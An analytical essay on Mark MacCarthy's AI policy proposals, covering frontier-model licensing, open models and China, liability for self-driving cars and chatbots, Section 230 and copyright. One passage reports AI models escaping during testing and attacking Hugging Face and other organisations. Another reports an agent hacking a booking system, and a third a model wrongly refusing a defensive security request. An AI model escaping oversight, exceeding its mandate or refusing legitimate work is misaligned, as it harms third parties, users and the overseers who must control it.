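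The second bill is close to what MacCarthy wanted in 2023 because it regulates uses, but it relies on the FTC across the whole economy, whereas he had divided the work among sector agencies. The first bill fills the gap in his earlier scheme by making someone responsible for dangers that belong to no sector. Schonander and MacCarthy admit that the two bills together probably wouldn't reassure the public. They also want a privacy law and protection against higher electricity bills from data centres.

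### Licences for frontier models

A month later MacCarthy went further in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, written with David Beier, managing director of the investment firm Bay City Capital. They want every frontier model to have a government licence (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026).

To get a licence, a company would need an audit from an approved independent auditor. NIST or a similar agency would set the standards, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. The audit would count as approved after a set time. This idea comes from US merger law, which lets companies complete a deal when the waiting period ends unless the government steps in. Serious violations would carry criminal and civil penalties.

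The standards would cover three risks:

- **Cybersecurity**, including automated attacks, disruption of critical infrastructure and large data breaches.
- **Biological risks**, meaning new viruses and help with designing bioweapons.
- **Loss of control**, where an AI system takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

Anyone who provides a model to the public would have to comply. Beier and MacCarthy reject the House draft's distinction between developers and deployers because companies such as OpenAI and Google are both, and could use the distinction to shift responsibility from one role to the other.

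Under Beier and MacCarthy's plan, federal law would override state law on biological weapons and cybersecurity, but states would keep their powers over consumer protection, privacy and compensation for injuries. They leave loss of control over AI off the list of overridden subjects without explaining why. They also praise Illinois for passing the first law requiring annual outside audits of large models, though their plan would presumably displace part of it.

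Beier and MacCarthy criticise the EU's AI Act for setting thresholds by computing power instead of actual risk. MacCarthy and Propp (2021), in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules*, were kinder to the first draft, calling it "nuanced" and a direct challenge to Silicon Valley's view that law should leave new technology alone. That draft mostly regulated particular uses, and the EU worked out its rules for general-purpose models later, so MacCarthy has been fairly consistent. But a licensing law needs a way to identify frontier models, and he and Beier don't offer one. Computing power is a crude measure, but a developer can at least estimate it before training starts.

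In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) draw heavily on the US government's treatment of Anthropic to argue for legislation. By their account, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from the market. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved US users.

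In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime. He and Beier want Congress to hold export orders to the same standards as the new licences, so that officials can't use the orders to get around the law.

The administration's other measures have been voluntary. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a June order lets companies give the government access to frontier models for thirty days before release. The Center for American Progress noted that the administration reportedly finished the framework for this access in August but did not publish it. CEPA's *AI Confusion* describes the administration's AI policy as "suffering from whiplash". All this supports MacCarthy's complaint that companies can't plan around rules that officials keep changing or won't publish.

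MacCarthy now proposes that frontier models need a licence, which is a change from his earlier views. He had already suggested a body derived from NIST in 2023, but he doubted then that approving models made sense, and in 2025 he still wanted testing to be voluntary. He also used to treat loss of control as a distraction, but now counts it among three risks that could keep a model off the market.

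In Just Security, MacCarthy says escapes by AI models made safety testing urgent. An OpenAI model got out during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models attacked three organisations, which the company did not name. Both companies found out only days or weeks later.

However, a licence for public release would not have stopped a model from escaping while its developer was still testing it. MacCarthy noticed this kind of gap in 2023, when he asked how China's regulator could check what developers did before release, but his new plan doesn't close it.

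He also hasn't returned to his warning that licences favour established companies. Automatic approval would limit delays, but a small developer would still have to pay for the audit. Automatic approval could also let a dangerous model through if the agency had too few staff to read the audit in time, which is a serious concern given CAISI's funding.

### Open models and cooperation with China

MacCarthy would apply the same tests to open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The issue became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models. US officials discussed restricting Chinese models, and MacCarthy argued in Just Security that any model that passed the tests should be allowed on the market.

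He thinks a ban would be protectionism in the name of safety, and he points out that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models. When Hugging Face had to defend itself against an attack, it first tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model.

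To enforce the tests, MacCarthy would require cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had a safety certificate before hosting them. This requirement would reach most business users. But people could keep the copies they already had, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model after it passes the tests. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem, so a certificate would give less assurance about an open model than about a closed one.

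His critics also worry about depending on a supplier in a rival country. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the former Biden official Chris McGuire says Washington objects to these models because they come from China, and notes that it already bans Chinese cars and routers on security grounds. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) accepts testing but, as its title indicates, adds restrictions. MacCarthy's tests would not remove the concern about dependence, because they would measure what a model can do.

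He has long favoured talking to China about AI. In 2023 he supported Britain's decision to invite China to a global AI summit, and argued that Western regulators could learn from Chinese rules without accepting Chinese censorship. In July 2026 he and Schonander proposed modest goals for a planned US–China dialogue. Technical experts would compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, with no treaty and no bargaining over chip exports. They said a 2024 meeting in Geneva had failed partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They wrote that any wider global forum should remain "rigidly non-regulatory".

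Within weeks, MacCarthy suggested a much more ambitious plan in Just Security. A neutral international agency would test AI models, and all governments would defer to its findings. The United States could use the talks planned for September to invite China to help build the agency. This plan is hard to reconcile with a non-regulatory forum. If every government deferred to the test results, the agency would in practice decide which models could be sold, even if it only ran tests and left the decisions to governments. In September, the Center for American Progress noted conflicting reports about whether the AI talks would happen.

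## Who should pay when AI causes harm

Licences can prevent some harm, but AI systems will still injure people, and MacCarthy thinks the company that provides the system should usually pay. For both self-driving cars and chatbots, he thinks the company should be liable if a person would be liable for doing what the machine did.

### Four standards for self-driving cars

John Villasenor, a law professor at UCLA, explained the main legal terms in a 2014 paper for Brookings. A manufacturer is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, for example by testing automatic brakes only on dry roads. Under strict liability, it can owe damages even if it took every possible care, but the victim normally still has to show that the product was defective. A car mistakenly shipped with prototype software has a manufacturing defect. A design defect is a flaw in the plan for the product, so every car of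 that model has it. To identify design defects, courts often use a risk-utility test, in which they consider whether another design would have reduced the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive.

Villasenor thought these rules could handle self-driving cars. MacCarthy would keep them, but he doesn't think they are enough. In *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (Brookings, 2025), he compares four liability standards for driverless cars such as Waymo's robotaxis.

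MacCarthy calls existing law the product negligence standard, under which the victim must prove that a design or manufacturing flaw led to the crash. The name is slightly imprecise, because courts already apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. His strict liability standard makes the manufacturer pay for any crash its car causes, even if the car had no defect. Under the reasonable human driver standard, the manufacturer pays if a competent, attentive and unimpaired person would have avoided the crash. The reasonable computer driver standard compares the car with other self-driving cars, using the industry average, an industry code or the best available technology.

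MacCarthy wants to keep product negligence and add the reasonable human driver standard, which he takes from the law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman. Adding it would require a new law that gives the "computer driver" a duty of care and makes the manufacturer pay when the computer driver breaks that duty. Courts wouldn't have to decide whether software can be a legal person.

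His main reason is that victims know little about how the car works. The manufacturer has the training, testing and upgrade records and employs most of the people who understand them. To pass a risk-utility test, the victim's expert would have to show that the company missed an affordable upgrade, and sometimes no such upgrade existed. Comparing the car with a careful human driver is easier because jurors already know how a careful person drives.

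Courts might avoid this problem without a new law. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could infer fault from that alone. If judges did this routinely, they would be applying something close to MacCarthy's standard, though a statute would make the result more predictable.

The law professor David Vladeck prefers strict liability for "inexplicable" crashes, which nobody can trace to a human mistake. He argues that the victims are blameless, the manufacturers can absorb the cost, and both sides would save on legal fees. He also thinks companies would innovate more if they could predict their liability.

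MacCarthy replies that nobody knows at the outset which crashes are inexplicable, and that going to court to find out would use up the savings. The alternative is to apply strict liability to every crash a self-driving car causes, but then a company would pay even when its car drove as well as a careful person. He thinks this would be prohibitively expensive. His point about sorting the crashes is convincing, but he gives no figures for the cost, and a company whose cars rarely crash might afford it.

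MacCarthy rejects the computer driver standard as a replacement because it could excuse terrible driving. Self-driving cars have driven into wet cement and on the wrong side of the road. If every company's cars made the same mistake, each company could say that its own car had driven normally. Jurors would also have to guess what a rival's car would have done, which brings back the technical disputes he wants to avoid.

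### How the standards apply to three crashes

Suppose a robotaxi drives past traffic cones and hits a road worker. A careful person would have stopped, but no other self-driving car would have. In another crash, a child runs out from behind a van. No person could have braked in time, but a rival company's car would have. In a third, a robotaxi skids on ice that no person or sensor could have detected, and hits a parked car.

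| Standard | Road worker: only a human would have avoided it | Child: only a rival's car would have avoided it | Ice: neither would have avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product negligence | Probably doesn't pay, unless the victim proves a better design was feasible | Pays if the victim proves the rival's design was a reasonable alternative | Doesn't pay |
| Strict liability | Pays | Pays | Pays |
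| Reasonable human driver | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Reasonable computer driver | Probably doesn't pay | Pays if the rival's car sets the benchmark | Doesn't pay |
| MacCarthy's combination | Pays | Pays only if the product claim succeeds | Doesn't pay |

MacCarthy's combination works best for the road worker. The child's family would have to bring the kind of product case that he says is very hard to win. Bryant Walker Smith, another law professor, would hold the company liable if either a human or a comparable automated system could have done better. MacCarthy says he and Smith reach roughly the same conclusion, but Smith's rule would help the family more because it could rely directly on the other system's performance.

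The owner of the parked car gets nothing under MacCarthy's approach, just as if a careful person had skidded into it. This treats people and machines alike, but one of his own complaints about existing product law is that it leaves blameless victims unpaid.

### Average safety and fault in a single crash

MacCarthy admits that his approach gives companies little incentive to make cars safer than human drivers. Under the human driver standard, a company isn't liable when no person could have avoided the crash, and companies can usually defeat the product claims that remain. He would therefore rely on regulators to raise safety above the human level. They could, for example, require cars to react to a pedestrian faster than a person can, and test whether the cars do. He says the current recall system is not enough, but he doesn't design a replacement.

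MacCarthy describes human drivers as "pretty safe", with about one fatal accident every 100 million miles. He cites 42,795 deaths over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or one death every 75 million miles. Fatal crashes are slightly less frequent than deaths because some crashes kill several people, so his figure is a generous rounding but not a serious error. The average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, whom his legal standard excludes, so a self-driving car could match the average and still often fall short of the careful driver he has in mind.

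Waymo's own analyses show that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because they are so rare even with human drivers that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance to allow a meaningful comparison.

A company whose driverless cars are safe on average can still be at fault in a particular crash, just as a person with a spotless record is still liable for running a red light. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. If one of them had hit a worker, Waymo would probably have been liable under the human driver standard, however safe its fleet was overall. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so there was nobody to compensate and only a regulator could act. This supports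 MacCarthy's view that liability and regulation serve different purposes.

### Who pays for a chatbot's advice

MacCarthy (2025) applied the same idea to chatbots in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, published less than two weeks after his essay on cars. He argued that a company should be liable if its chatbot gives advice, guidance or recommendations that would make a person liable for giving them. The company would also have any free speech defence that a person would have.

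If a doctor uses a chatbot to help treat a patient, the doctor pays for any mistake, just as if no AI had been involved. MacCarthy does not discuss whether the doctor could recover the money from the AI company. If the patient asks the chatbot directly, he would hold the AI company responsible for practising medicine without a licence, and for any answer that would be malpractice if a doctor gave it.

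In the Air Canada case, a chatbot gave a passenger bad advice about refunds, and the judge held the airline responsible. The airline, as the deployer, had to answer for the chatbot as it would for an employee.

It is less clear who should pay when a start-up builds a therapy app on another company's model, because MacCarthy puts liability on the "provider", which could mean either company. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) suggested letting the victim recover the full amount from any responsible company and leaving the companies to divide the bill. This rule, called joint and several liability, would fit MacCarthy's test well because victims rarely know which company made the mistake.

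MacCarthy doesn't think a disclaimer should be a complete defence. He imagines a carmaker announcing that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not rely on them. Product law requires products to be reasonably safe for foreseeable uses, and people will foreseeably ask chatbots about their health and act on the answers. So companies must either make the answers safe or stop their chatbots from giving them. He cites a study that found warnings in fewer than 1% of AI models' answers to medical questions in 2025. The brake comparison shows why a warning shouldn't excuse everything, though it is a little unfair, because a user can check a chatbot's answer with a doctor, while a driver can't do much about failed brakes.

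### Where the human comparison is hard to apply

MacCarthy writes that a company practises without a licence whenever its chatbot responds to a user's medical or legal question. This goes further than his own test, and it could make even an accurate answer to a general question illegal. A librarian who explains the symptoms of a blood clot is not practising medicine, and neither is the author of a health book. The comparison with a doctor makes more sense when users describe their own symptoms and the chatbot tells them what to do.

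Liability depends a lot on which kind of human a court compares the AI to. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) argues that courts have long been reluctant to punish publishers for bad advice, and that the same protection should cover chatbots. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a pastor who says that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. His claim may be strong if the court compares ChatGPT to a doctor, but it looks much weaker if the comparison is to an author or a spiritual adviser.

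The test is also hard to apply when liability depends on what someone knew. A widow is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn anyone. A person who answered the shooter's questions would be an accomplice only if they knowingly helped with the attack. MacCarthy says chatbots have no consciousness, so he needs a rule for whose knowledge counts, but he doesn't give one.

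Some AI products have no good human counterpart. No profession sets standards for an artificial companion that talks to a lonely teenager at any hour for months, and friends have few legal duties to each other. In the case against Character.AI over harm from such a companion, the plaintiffs argue that the product was badly designed. MacCarthy supports claims like this and offers his test as a principle that connects them to other kinds of liability. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note that many of the accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta. For these cases, a social media app may be a more useful comparison than a person.

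MacCarthy's test covers advice, but AI agents now act on their own. Axios reports that an Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. A person who did that would be liable, so the test could easily extend to actions. It would still need a rule for dividing the cost between the AI company and a user who didn't ask the agent to hack anything.

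### Strict liability or existing law

Arnold wants strict liability for the most dangerous cases, including attacks on critical infrastructure, harm from biological or chemical weapons, and harm from models that copy themselves or pursue their own goals. Existing law may not hold the developer liable in these cases, either because a criminal's deliberate act came between the model and the harm or because the model's behaviour was unforeseeable. The human-comparison test would not help much, since a person is not usually liable for someone else's unforeseeable crime.

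Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to prevent these harms, without making victims prove what a careful AI company would have done. But no company could pay for a pandemic, so strict liability can't replace the licences and tests MacCarthy now supports. Courts are also unlikely to adopt it on their own. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they probably won't impose it on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means.

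In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) argues against special liability rules for AI. A job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether a manager or an algorithm made the decision. Extra liability could discourage companies from using systems that are less biased than people, and large firms can afford the audits and lawyers more easily than start-ups. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which a company can't escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI.

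This argument is stronger against Colorado's AI law than against MacCarthy. The Colorado law puts special duties on companies that use AI for important decisions, while MacCarthy's test mostly holds companies to the rules that already apply to people. Lyons would have more reason to object to MacCarthy's position on unlicensed practice, which could lead to penalties for a chatbot's answer that a website could lawfully publish.

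### Replacing Section 230 for platforms

Section 230 raises a separate problem, because it can block a claim before a court considers who was at fault. Since a 1997 appeals court ruling, *Zeran v. America Online*, courts have protected platforms even when the platforms know a user's post is illegal. Matthew Herrick repeatedly asked the dating app Grindr to stop someone from using it to harass him, but the courts dismissed his case against the company.

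MacCarthy (2023), in *Congress Should Reform Section 230 in Light of the Oral Argument*, proposed repealing all of Section 230 and replacing it with a narrower immunity. A platform would lose its protection for any item it knew was illegal and failed to act on quickly. A user's notice would establish that knowledge if it identified the item and explained why it was illegal. Even without immunity, the platform would be liable only if the victim showed that it had broken some other law.

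He borrows the details from the EU and from the US law on online copyright infringement. Under the copyright law, a user can object when a platform removes something, and the platform must restore it unless whoever requested the removal goes to court within ten days. He argued for the idea earlier in Brookings' *Back to the future for Section 230 reform*, where he also suggests penalties for abuse and perhaps limiting the system to the largest platforms.

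Google's lawyer told the Supreme Court in 2023 that a system like this would cause a "deluge" of complaints and lawsuits, which Google might survive but smaller companies such as Yelp would not. MacCarthy replies that the copyright system has produced neither a flood of lawsuits nor mass removals. But copyright is an easier case, because a platform can often tell whether a video copies a film. It can't easily check a review that says a restaurant poisoned a customer, so deleting the review is the safe choice. The EU rule would help, because a notice counts only if a diligent company could see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. MacCarthy accepts that some excessive removal is unavoidable.

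Courts have begun to weaken Section 230 without action by Congress. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a platform cannot appeal immediately when a judge denies it immunity. Cope (2026) warns of long and expensive lawsuits in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. MacCarthy wrote in 2021 that Section 230 was valuable to platforms mainly because it ended cases early. Platforms are now losing some of that protection without getting the safeguards he proposed.

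### Section 230 and generative AI

MacCarthy sees no need for a notice system for AI companies because he does not think Section 230 protects them. He and Schonander wrote in June 2026 that this lack of protection was "generally acknowledged", since the law covers what users say and a chatbot's answer comes at least partly from the company's model. Brown writes in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees. Nolan (2025) reported in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* that Character.AI did not raise the defence when a family sued it over a 14-year-old's suicide.

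"Generally acknowledged" is too strong, though. The James Madison Institute paper argues that chatbots mostly rework material from users and other third parties, so Section 230 should usually apply. It proposes an exception when a model invents a damaging claim about a real person, but only if the user didn't prompt the claim, the victim suffered actual harm, and the company failed to act after being notified. MacCarthy wants a similar system for social media. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, argue that a generative tool is neutral because it works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful.

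In March 2026 a federal judge in California rejected that argument in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors said that Meta's AI had written some of the text in fraudulent ads, and the judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread such ads. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge dismissed *Bouck* as well in June because federal securities law barred it. By arguing that Meta had helped write the false statements, the investors had turned it into a securities case.

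In July, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit against Google. Starbuck says Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to sexual assaults and a white supremacist. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage and left the new questions about AI for later. In Germany, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries because it considered the summaries Google's own content.

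These rulings support MacCarthy's reading, but they are early decisions by trial courts. The harder cases will probably involve chatbots that repeat what they found elsewhere, and many chatbot answers mix such material with new text. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that immunity often still applies when an AI system extracts quotes or snippets as a search engine does, but that chatbots usually generate something new.

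### Copyright and AI training

MacCarthy is much more favourable to AI companies on copyright. In Brookings' *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025), he argues that training a model on lawfully obtained works is probably fair use, which requires no permission, because the model doesn't replace the works it was trained on. Meta trained a model on a pirated copy of his book *Regulating Digital Industries*, and he doubts he lost any sales as a result, though he thinks the piracy could get Meta into legal trouble. He thinks it is too early to make companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on, since disclosure would serve little purpose if training is legal. But he wants Congress to consider giving artists control over AI imitations of their recognisable style, and he would let people copyright work they make with AI if their prompts show enough creativity.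 He expects the main conflict to be between media companies and their own workers, which copyright can't resolve. He would handle it with agreements like the Hollywood writers' 2023 contract, which protects their pay and credit when studios use AI. His conclusions on copyright, unlike those in most of his work, suit Meta and Amazon, which donate to Brookings.
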